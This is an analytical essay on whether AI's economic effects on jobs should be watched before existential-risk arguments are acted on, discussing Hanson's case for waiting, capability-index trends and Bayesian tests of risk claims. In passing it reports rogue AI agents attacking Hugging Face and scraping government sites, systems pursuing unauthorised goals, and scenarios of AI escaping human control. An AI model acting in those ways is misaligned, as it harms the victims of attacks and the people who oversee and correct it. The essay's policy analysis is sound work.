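# Should Economic Disruption from AI Be Watched Before Existential-Risk Arguments Are Taken Up?

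## What it means to put economic evidence first

Some economists, technologists and policymakers hold that warnings of human extinction, or of disasters on a similar scale, should be taken up only after artificial intelligence (AI) has visibly disrupted jobs, growth or markets. Others reply that the economic evidence may come too late or measure the wrong thing. The dispute is about *sequencing*, the view that people should settle or act on one AI question before turning to another.

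The US jobs report of 4 December 2026 shows how the disagreement can start. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force. Even so, the rate was low, at 4.0%, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

Suppose two officials are reading that report. One recalls that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts this forecast with the doubts of people who study labour markets. Unemployment is nowhere near 10%, and the official reasons that if the people who build AI cannot predict its effect on jobs, their warnings about extinction can wait. His colleague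 replies that Amodei's five years are not up, and that the argument would not persuade her even if they were. She thinks the 4% reflects what firms have done with AI so far, while the warnings concern what much more capable systems might do.

The two could argue for an hour without finding a fact they disagree on, partly because "can wait" is ambiguous. The official might mean that he doubts the warnings, that he would put off legislation, or that he would rather spend the money elsewhere. People also use the words for the dangers in very different senses.

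### What the words mean

*Economic disruption* means large, measurable changes in employment, wages, productivity or growth that AI causes. The headline unemployment rate is only one place to look for it. The rate could stay at 4% while many workers moved out of the occupations AI was automating, or jump to 8% because of a recession that had nothing to do with AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* gives a more specific test. If generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk of automation.

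*Transformative AI* is a far more demanding term, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The phrase comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) offers several ways for a system to qualify. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that remakes civilisation. It might perform, at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it might be a surveillance or weapons technology with effects on the same scale. None of this requires a machine with human-like consciousness, or even one with most human abilities. The test about jobs depends on what a system can do, so a system could pass it before any firm had laid anybody off.

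In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser says readers tend to underestimate how much change the term implies. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. Even Amodei's 20% unemployment, though a severe economic disruption, would fall well short of a transformation by that standard.

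*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or societal collapse, whether or not the harm is permanent. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, reaching an advanced state that is irreparably flawed, and reaching a good one but later ruining it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples that involve no extinction, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Such a regime might kill rather few people.

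*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes the two terms by the chance of recovery. Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why that chance might matter so much. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

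In practice few people keep to these distinctions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme", "existential" and "long-term" interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still puts catastrophic and existential risks into a single category. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, a threshold that one airliner crash can exceed. The claim that AI will cause no catastrophe without first disrupting the economy could therefore be about a bad accident or about human extinction, and the evidence that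 bears on one may have little to do with the other.

### Three claims under one heading

The official's "can wait" covers three claims. The *belief claim* is that economic evidence should decide what people believe about existential risk from AI. The *policy claim* is that governments should hold back policy on existential risk until that evidence arrives. The *priority claim* is that present harms, such as biased decisions by software or invasions of privacy, should get attention and money first. People often treat these as one claim because somebody who holds one often holds all three, but none implies the others.

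An actuary might accept only the belief claim. She thinks the economy is the right place to look for signs of very powerful AI, sees few, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in a thousand. She still wants safety rules now, because her profession exists to act on small probabilities of large losses. By Bostrom's arithmetic, if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there is room for about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. This calculation counts a possible future life as equal to a present one, which many philosophers reject. If the actuary accepts it, she has another reason to reject the priority claim, even if her estimate of the risk stays at one in a thousand.

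A legislator might accept only the policy claim. Suppose laboratory tests of AI systems, not economic evidence, have convinced him that the danger is real. He would still hold off on a law until AI has disrupted an industry or two, because until then he cannot tell which firms and uses the law needs to cover. He may also think that resources saved now will go further later, a consideration that the economist Robin Hanson raises in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He need not spend the money on present harms in the meantime, and might keep it for the law he expects to need.

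The priority claim has its own supporters, and a campaigner against discriminatory hiring software could be one of them. She thinks the unemployment rate is irrelevant. She doubts the extinction arguments on philosophical grounds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) connects doubts of this kind to the choice between causes: if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weaker than they look, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive things to work on. She also believes that society owes most to people who are already badly off, and this belief would motivate her even if the extinction arguments were sound. She would not object if a parliament decided to regulate the most powerful AI systems tomorrow, provided this took nothing away from her own cause.

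Moving from one claim to another requires a further principle. To conclude that policy should wait, an official who doubts the warnings needs a principle such as, perhaps, that governments should not act on doubtful dangers. To conclude that present harms should come first, he needs another about the best use of scarce money. A colleague can share his doubts and dispute either principle. She can also think his doubts are mistaken and still agree with him about where this year's budget should go.

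### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Many people in the debate overlook these distinctions and sort issues into "near-term" and "long-term". They count job loss as near-term and AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and pursue goals that clash with human interests, as long-term. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers mix five things when they use these labels: when an issue arises, what technological capability it involves, how speculative it is, how high the stakes are, and how long the effects last. Even a single author can switch between them. One AI policy guide they cite defines near-term issues by date, as those that society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

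Job loss and takeover look less like opposites once each dimension has its own row.

| Dimension | Job loss from AI | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| When it arises | Now, or within a few years | Unknown; guesses run from this decade to never |
| Capability involved | Existing systems for some tasks, much stronger ones for most jobs | Systems able to resist or outwit the people who try to correct them |
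| Certainty | Open to measurement, though its size and causes are in dispute | A matter of argument and indirect evidence, with no past case |
| Stakes | The livelihoods of millions of people | Everyone alive, and everyone who might come after |
| How long effects last | Years for a worker, perhaps generations for a region | For good, if people never regain control |

Economic disruption and existential risk differ sharply in their stakes, but much less than the labels suggest in how capable the AI must be. Software that takes over part of a clerk's work already exists, but software that could replace most workers would meet Open Philanthropy's test for transformative AI, and would be at least close in capability to the systems that worry people who fear a takeover. The two concerns also can't be neatly separated by how long their effects last. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices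 that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, which would make them a long-term effect of near-term technology. Extinction could also happen without a takeover. Swoboda and colleagues describe a route in which people use AI to create and release biological weapons, which would not require a machine of superhuman intelligence.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an official assessment, covers both labour market impacts and loss of control, and sorts them by how the harm comes about. It classifies loss of control as a malfunction and job loss as a "systemic" risk. It also counts both as "emerging" risks, a group in which some harms are already well documented and others remain uncertain but could be severe.

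Confusion over the labels can derail an argument, as in a case Prunkl and Whittlestone describe. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem at that point. Etzioni had used evidence about when superhuman AI would arrive to dispute a claim about how much harm it could do. An official who answers a warning of extinction with a jobs report showing little disruption may be doing something similar, unless he can explain how the report bears on the warning.

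As a modest remedy, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to say whether they mean the timing of impacts or the level of capability, to treat both as matters of degree, and to state the beliefs behind their priorities.

### More than two camps

The names of the issues are also used as labels for the people who work on them. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but it was sharply criticized by other researchers, who thought it gave too much weight to speculative risks and too little to harms that the industry was already causing. Press coverage and social media presented the dispute as a contest between two camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety".

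Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue against that view and go further than Prunkl and Whittlestone in criticizing its vocabulary. They argue that "near term" is inaccurate, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can belittle the people who work on them as short-sighted. "Long term" is probably inaccurate too, they argue, since the difficulty of controlling AI may cause significant harm within a decade, and it flatters its users as far-sighted. They also object to using "safety" to refer only to extinction, because a person whom a faulty police algorithm picks out has safety at stake too. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise notes that writers often define the whole field by catastrophic harms from future systems.

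Their larger point is that opinions about AI vary along many lines at once. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether technology companies gain from talk of extinction, and whether freely available models are dangerous. These answers may correlate, but plenty of people hold combinations that fit neither of the two stereotyped camps. For example, one person might expect mass automation within ten years and think an AI takeover absurd, while another fears a takeover but expects offices to look much the same until shortly before it. Steady unemployment figures should make the first person doubt their forecast a good deal, but should hardly change the second person's view.

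Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the divide is real. They identify one root disagreement about fact, which is how likely people are to build autonomous AI they cannot control. Separately, they find a difference in values. One side is inclined to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other is inclined to help those who carry the heaviest burdens today. The disagreement about fact concerns the belief claim, while the difference in values is closer to the priority claim. Someone could change their mind about one without changing it about the other.

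It is harder to establish how hostile the two research fields are to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, fewer than the 59 that tried to connect the two fields' problems. The 95.4% figure probably overstates the estrangement, because AI takeover may simply be irrelevant to a paper on, for example, fairness in lending. The low number of confrontational papers is evidence against open hostility between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both literatures return to some of the same problems, including opaque systems, irreproducible results, and weak governance.

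## The argument for waiting and watching

The official with the jobs report could make a better case than he did. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, gives reasons for putting off most work on controlling advanced AI until people can see how such systems behave in use. His argument, which he posted on his blog Overcoming Bias, comes down to five premises:

1. AI will advance and spread as earlier broad technologies did, such as energy and transport. Many competing suppliers will sell systems of similar ability at similar prices, and those abilities will grow gradually, no faster than customers can put them to use.
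2. AIs will help and harm people mainly through roles that people already fill, such as employer, supplier or army.
3. Competition and liability limit the harm that anyone in such a role can do.
4. Methods of control depend on the details of how a system does its work, and nobody yet knows those details for the systems that would matter most.
5. Money that people invest now will pay for more analysis later.

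Hanson concludes that planning far in advance how to control AIs is not worth much effort. This conclusion is about when to work on the problem, and someone could accept it and still think a catastrophe fairly likely in the end. It therefore supports the policy claim more than the belief claim.

The argument relies on economic evidence because it assumes that AI will spread gradually. If AI's abilities never get far ahead of what customers can use, its share of the economy is a fair guide to how powerful it has become. In 2022 Hanson put that share below 5% and thought it had a long way to go. He did not say in the post how high it should get before the waiting ends. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of a 2019 interview, reports a broader expectation that concrete signs of trouble will appear before it is too late. Those signs need not be economic; a series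 of accidents with warehouse robots might be as good a warning as a fall in employment.

### Familiar roles and the limits on harm

Hanson lists many roles, including friends and lovers, citizens and politicians, and criminals and their victims. When an AI takes over one side of such a relationship, he expects it to hurt people in much the same ways as the human it replaced. One of his examples is a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm soon notices and replaces it.

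The list is so broad that few harms fall outside it. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, mentions "rogue" AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and others that extracted data from Australian government websites. Hanson could classify both cases under "criminal and victim", even though the victims had no dealings with the agents. The premise about roles would then hold, but the argument would depend more on the premise that something limits the harm in each role. Competition protects workers by giving them a choice of employers, but crime victims rely on police and courts, which have little experience in catching AI agents.

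Hanson also considers an AI that runs a firm and stops answering to its investors, or runs an army and stops answering to its government. He grants that it might do substantial damage before anyone could cut off its supplies. But firms and armies have always been vulnerable to coups, and he thinks the usual safeguards are good enough. He sees little danger to outsiders, since one person losing control of their firm does not much threaten others. Where bystanders are at risk, as with cars, planes and nuclear power plants, he would rely on liability and insurance.

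This works well for the taxi firm but less well as the possible damage grows. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, a thousandth of the expected harm to others. Hanson wants owners to show that they have enough cover for other people's losses, but no insurer could credibly promise $10 trillion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to make a claim. His point about outsiders also seems much weaker for armies than for firms, because a country that loses control of its army can endanger its neighbours.

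Competition limits harm only while several parties are roughly comparable in strength. Hanson is fairly relaxed about this. He says that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any one person, that people do not seem much worse off for it, and that in future people would have AI advisers too. Roger Myerson (2026) is less confident. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the technology that raises productivity may also concentrate global power in a way that could undermine vital political institutions unless people reinforce their local foundations. Myerson is an economist who, like Hanson, takes comparisons with past technologies seriously, but he is more worried about harm that people discover too late to avert.

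Hanson discusses one fear that isn't tied to any particular role. It is that the world may be stable only because of a fragile mix of habits, beliefs and institutions, and that AI could speed up change until that mix breaks down. He replies that people have had the same fear about immigration, social media and genetic engineering, and that anyone who holds it should try to slow change in general. His reply is too quick, because if AI became the main source of faster change, slowing AI would be the obvious way to slow change.

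### What waiting buys

Plenty of history supports the premise about details. Nobody in 1880 could have designed air traffic control, no matter how much government funding they had. But the premise gets weaker as details emerge. In 2022 Hanson could write that no machine learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. By October 2026 economists were debating what to do about agents that had attacked real targets. Anyone waiting to see how AIs go wrong in practice now has cases to study, and by Hanson's own reasoning that makes work on control more valuable than before. These may still be the wrong cases to study if much stronger systems fail in other ways.

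His investment point is easy to put into numbers. The *real interest rate* is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. If a foundation invests $1 billion at a real rate of 5% for 20 years, it ends up with

$1 billion × 1.05<sup>20</sup> ≈ $2.65 billion

in today's money. Spending the billion now is therefore the better choice only if a dollar of work today does more than 2.65 times as much good as a dollar of work in 20 years. With the details still unknown, that is a demanding test.

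The gain shrinks under less favorable assumptions. If researchers' pay rises 2% a year faster than prices, the $2.65 billion will pay for only about 1.8 times as many researchers as $1 billion does now. If the real interest rate is also 2%, waiting will not increase the number of researchers the money can pay for. The length of the wait matters even more. A foundation that expects to need its money in three years gains about 16% by investing it at 5%, which is a weak reason to leave a promising project unfunded.

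The investment argument fails when more money cannot make the work go faster. A study that follows people for ten years takes ten years on any budget. Training a generation of specialists takes most of a decade, and building an inspection body that rival governments trust probably does too. Suppose a preparation takes ten years, and an official thinks dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 30. If he starts now, the chance that they arrive before he finishes is one in three. If he invests the money and starts in ten years, his budget will be 63% larger, but the chance of finishing too late rises to two in three.

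Hanson allows for cases like this. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that people should usually wait until a problem shows itself "in a substantial form", but that early action could make sense where there is unusual early leverage or an early choice to make. So he would want a reason why each project has to start now. There is one for training inspectors, but probably not for designing the control system for a machine that nobody can yet describe.

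### Could progress come in jumps?

The best-known reason for treating AI as an exception is *lumpy progress*, meaning progress that comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps and can put one developer far ahead. Hanson names two people who expect it: Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who used to share a blog with him, and Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*.

In Yudkowsky's version, often called "foom", computers stay familiar, weak and slow to improve until a single system with very powerful general abilities suddenly appears, escapes control and overwhelms every other power on Earth. Hanson reads both men as assuming that a few key insights remain to be found, and that the first team to find them will leap far ahead of everyone else. Such a leap could happen if, for example, an AI that is good at AI research helps build a better one, which then does the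 same.

A jump of this kind would undermine most of Hanson's premises. The system would have no competitors to restrain it, and engineers would have no weaker version to practice on while they learned the details of control. The official could learn very little from AI's share of the economy, because the dangerous system might not have been on the market long enough to displace anybody.

*Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, by Hanania, recounts how Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about this for well over a decade. Hanson accepts that change is often lumpy within a small area of technology, but says the lumps even out over wider areas. Suppose AI's overall ability is the average of 100 equally important skills. A breakthrough that doubles one of them raises the average by 1%, and a hundred such breakthroughs at scattered times would look like fairly steady growth. "Mental tasks" is a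 wider category than energy or transport, so a breakthrough that transformed all mental tasks would have to be bigger than any in those fields. Hanson sees nothing like that in the history of tools, computers or machine learning.

The arithmetic depends on the breakthroughs being separate. If a single insight doubled all 100 skills, the average would double too. So the two sides disagree about whether better thinking has a common core that a team could discover. Hanson finds such a core implausible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is something like a separate species. They do not mean that its effects will be small, since they count electricity as a "normal" technology too.

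### What the capabilities index shows

By late 2026, the evidence on lumpiness was much better than what Hanson had in 2022. The research group Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Some of the index's recent rise appears to reflect a common insight, one that improves many skills at once. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several other measures sped up around the same time, though it cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers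 are hard to check. This is a broader improvement than Hanson's picture of scattered local advances would suggest.

However, it did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored 140, above both models OpenAI had released four months earlier. Leads in general have become shorter. GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and no other developer's model passed it for almost a year. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led its closest rival from another company by nearly six points, but Anthropic overtook it in less than seven weeks.

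The scores from autumn 2026 mostly continue this pattern. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software. Hanson's first premise predicts such a market, in which several suppliers have similar overall ability but are better at different tasks.

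Then on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating Astra's record of 169. A trend line that starts from the first reasoning models and rises 14 points a year would have reached only about 167 by that date, so Fable 5.2 was roughly six months ahead of the trend. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) connect the result with recent discussion of AI's contributions to AI research, which could accelerate progress, but caution that it is "just one data point". Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 at the top of the index within about a week.

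What the November jump implies depends on its cause. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration of 2024 was at first OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. The popular explanation for the later speed-up is that AI agents had begun to help with AI development. If so, the feedback that could produce a runaway lead may have started. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic was late in getting a benefit from reasoning methods that OpenAI already had. In that case, one large improvement reached two companies at different times, and there is less reason to expect another.

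Overall, the index supports Hanson's view that one developer is unlikely to stay far ahead, but is somewhat at odds with his doubt that a single idea can speed up a whole field. The first point matters more to his argument, because competition requires rivals of similar strength but not slow progress. However, the scores would not reflect a lead that a company kept secret, and a gap of a few points does not show whether the stronger model can do something dangerous that the weaker one cannot.

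High scores also do not translate directly into useful work. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That fits Hanson's expectation of slow, task-by-task displacement. It also suggests that models' abilities can exceed what customers get out of them, which makes the economy a less reliable gauge than his first premise implies.

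### If progress is gradual, why start early?

Hanson ends by challenging people who reject Yudkowsky's extreme scenario but still regard AI risk as a terribly important project right now. He asks why early work on control would be especially valuable if AI isn't unusually lumpy. He doesn't mind small groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios, but he objects that such a large fraction of the people who take the long-term future seriously treat the sudden jump as their default.

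A reply in *Linkpost*, an online thread about the post, objects that Hanson gives his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk, and that lumpiness is only one reason for concern. The objection has some merit. Hanson and many of the people he is addressing each think the other side has the burden of proof. He starts from past technologies and asks why AI should be different, while they start from the thought that a system more capable than its owners, with goals they did not intend, would be dangerous however slowly it arrived.

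A more direct answer is that gradual progress can still be fast, so the argument about elapsed time does not depend on a sudden jump. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the best ECI score rose from 137 to 162, and no single step was larger than about six points. If work on an inspection body that takes ten years to build had begun at the start of that period, it would have been less than a fifth complete by the end.

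Competition could also cause the problem. Suppose each firm in an industry hands more of its decisions to AI because rivals that have done so are cheaper. Each step makes sense for the firm taking it. If the systems have a flaw that appears only later, the taxi firm's remedy of dropping the AI may no longer be available, because the people who did the scheduling have left and other suppliers' systems have the same flaw. Hanson would presumably answer that investors have every reason to check for this beforehand. But they have much less reason to protect everyone else than to protect their own firm.

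These answers support early work on training people, building institutions and learning to measure what AI systems can do, but they give little support to detailed designs for controlling systems that do not exist yet. Measurement is especially important because a strategy of watching depends on it. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

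### Walls in advance or repairs afterwards

Two economists argued over a practical version of Hanson's question in October 2026. Daron Acemoglu of MIT had been posting daily questions about AI on Twitter, and Gans, who replied to each, collected the exchange in his newsletter.

Acemoglu thinks that AI companies may be producing "distorted intelligence", systems with impressive abilities that pursue imperfect targets in ways nobody authorised. He suspects that the rogue agents of 2026 were doing what their training had rewarded, and compares such systems to "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. His remedy, as Gans describes it, is to confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like an engineered pathogen than an everyday tool. This is one answer to Hanson's challenge, since it gives a reason for early restrictions that would hold even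 without superintelligence or another leap in AI.

Gans replies that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent, and that AI safety researchers have traditionally feared this combination. He objects mainly to the walls, because they would discourage experiments and leave the remaining ones in the hands of a few. If governments had built the walls earlier, he thinks, most people would never have heard of AI. He admits to a bias, because he is involved in an AI start-up that a very cautious regulator would probably not have allowed. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, and he is optimistic because people have learned to live with and manage other people, "with all their distortions".

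The comparison with people is only partly reassuring. An employer's 10,000 workers have different faults, and most won't go wrong on the same day, whereas 10,000 copies of one model all share the same fault. People have also had thousands of years to develop ways of managing each other, and they still rely on many barriers, such as prisons, medical licences and restrictions on who may handle pathogens. Gans's approach looks right for mistakes that someone can notice and undo, which probably covers most present uses of AI. Acemoglu's is easier to defend where a single failure could spread before anyone had time to respond, though he would have to say which domains those are.

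The choice between them also affects what an observer can learn by waiting. Gans's experiments would supply the details that Hanson says engineers need, but would cause some accidents. Acemoglu's walls would hold back both those details and much of the economic disruption. An official in a country that had adopted them might read years of jobs reports that showed little disruption and conclude that AI was weak, when the real reason was that his government had kept AI out of most workplaces.

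## Whether economic forecasts can test claims about existential risk

An official in a closed economy can learn nothing about the danger of AI from jobs reports that show little disruption, because he would see the same reports whether or not AI was dangerous. In a more open economy he can learn something from them, and he can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

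### What a quiet jobs report is worth

The amount depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Take an invented case. An official gives a 10% chance to the claim, R, that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2050. He plans to look at the economy at the end of 2028, and N is the finding that AI has caused no large job loss by then. If R is false, he thinks N has a probability of 0.9. If R is true he puts it at 0.6, since a quiet 2028 could easily come before a catastrophe in the 2040s. When 2028 ends quietly, his new belief in R is

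P(R | N) = P(N | R) × P(R) ÷ [P(N | R) × P(R) + P(N | not R) × P(not R)]

= (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 7%

R is true in 100 of 1,000 imagined futures, and 60 of those 100 are quiet in 2028. R is false in the other 900, and 810 of those are quiet. R is therefore true in 60 of the 870 quiet futures, or about 7%.

Now suppose the version of R he has heard includes a timetable, in which AI replaces most office workers by 2028 on the way to the catastrophe. If that version is true, the probability of a quiet 2028 is perhaps 0.1. If 2028 is in fact quiet, his belief in that version falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.82, or about 1%.

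If large job losses do appear, the official should also raise his belief in R to about 31%. On his figures, a quiet 2028 has a probability of 0.6 if R is true and 0.9 if it is false, so large job losses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 respectively.

| What he sees by the end of 2028 | Probability if R is true | Probability if R is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
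| No large job loss; R had no timetable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 7% |
| No large job loss; R predicted it by 2028 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1% |
| Large job loss; R had no timetable | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 31% |
| Large job loss; R predicted it by 2028 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50% |

So the result depends on whether the risk claim predicted early disruption, and risk claims differ a great deal on this. Yudkowsky's sudden jump would come before firms had put the system to work, so figures showing little disruption are about as likely on his view as on Hanson's sceptical one. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, and the official should hardly change his mind. The jobs data are a much stronger test of the view that firms will gradually hand over their decisions to AI until people can no longer take them back.

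The official's estimates after the two possible outcomes also constrain each other. With no timetable, he expects a quiet 2028 with probability 0.87, which would lower his estimate to 7%, and job losses with probability 0.13, which would raise it to 31%. Weighting those estimates by their probabilities gives the 10% he started with. The weighted average should always match his starting estimate, because if he knew his belief would fall whatever he saw, he should have lowered it already. So if mass unemployment would leave him at 10% because he would attribute it to ordinary automation, its absence must leave him at 10% too.

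### How much the figures for 2026 can tell apart

The probabilities depend on the date as well as the claim. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. On the modest path, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. On the extreme path, GDP growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is unemployed. Almost all of the difference between the paths comes after 2027, so the muted effects so far are consistent with both a future in which AI matters little and the very beginning of an upheaval.

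The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so an official who wants to use the jobs data to judge the risk of extinction must first infer the economic path from the data, and then infer from that path how likely R is. Suppose he thinks the economy is on the extreme path with a probability of 0.8 if R is true and 0.1 if R is false. Suppose also that quiet figures in 2026 have a probability of 0.85 on the extreme path and 0.95 on any other. Quiet figures then have a probability of 0.87 if R is true and 0.94 if it is false, so seeing them lowers his probability for R from 10% to 9.3%. He would learn far more by 2030. If quiet figures in that year have a probability of 0.05 on the extreme path and 0.9 on any other, seeing them would lower his probability for R from 10% to about 3%.

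The 0.8 is the least well supported of these invented numbers, though there is some reason to link the extreme path with the danger. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a general reader's guide to the model, says that this path would probably require AI that repeatedly improves itself, and many people fear that this process would lead to a loss of control. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme path was better read as a thought experiment.

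Korinek told Axios, for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how quickly AI capabilities grow and how quickly they spread through the economy. According to the same article, unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signals. A recession in 2027, for example, would raise unemployment in every scenario, so anyone watching only the headline rate would have to wait longer to tell the scenarios apart.

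### Trusting the forecasters less

People often confuse this argument with a separate one, which holds that if forecasters who warned of mass unemployment were wrong, others should trust them less when they warn of extinction.

Rohit Krishnan comes close to this in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, written after GPT-5's release. He recalls when fears of a runaway "intelligence explosion" led people to expect both imminent mass unemployment and possible extinction. He says the mood has since turned, partly because many people found GPT-5 disappointing (he did not), companies were slow to use AI, and no ill effects had followed from a steady stream of new models. One of his examples is the absence of "worldwide Pentagon hacks". That example is a little weaker now that AI agents have attacked Hugging Face, in 2026, though those attacks were on a much smaller scale.

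The credibility argument is sound within limits, which a second invented example illustrates. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that a certain forecaster is reliable. A reliable forecaster would have an 80% chance of warning of extinction if the danger were real and a 10% chance if it were not. An unreliable one would have a 50% chance of giving the warning in either case. When she hears the warning, her estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 10% to about 19%.

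Then the same forecaster's prediction of mass job losses fails. She thinks reliable forecasters get such predictions wrong 30% of the time and unreliable ones 80% of the time, so the chance that he is reliable drops from 50% to 27%. Her estimate of the risk falls to 14%, which cancels about half of what his warning added. No number of further failures could lower it below 10%, her estimate before anybody warned her, because distrusting him gives her a reason to ignore his warning but no evidence that it is false.

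The argument is therefore strongest for people who believe in the danger because experts say so. People who have worked through the reasons themselves can check whether the failed forecast relied on any of those reasons.

Who made each forecast also matters. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, Gizmodo reported. His stated reason was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, making it pursue the goals its makers intend. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI in the coming year. If McCrory turns out to be wrong about jobs, that is no reason to doubt Hubinger's judgement about alignment.

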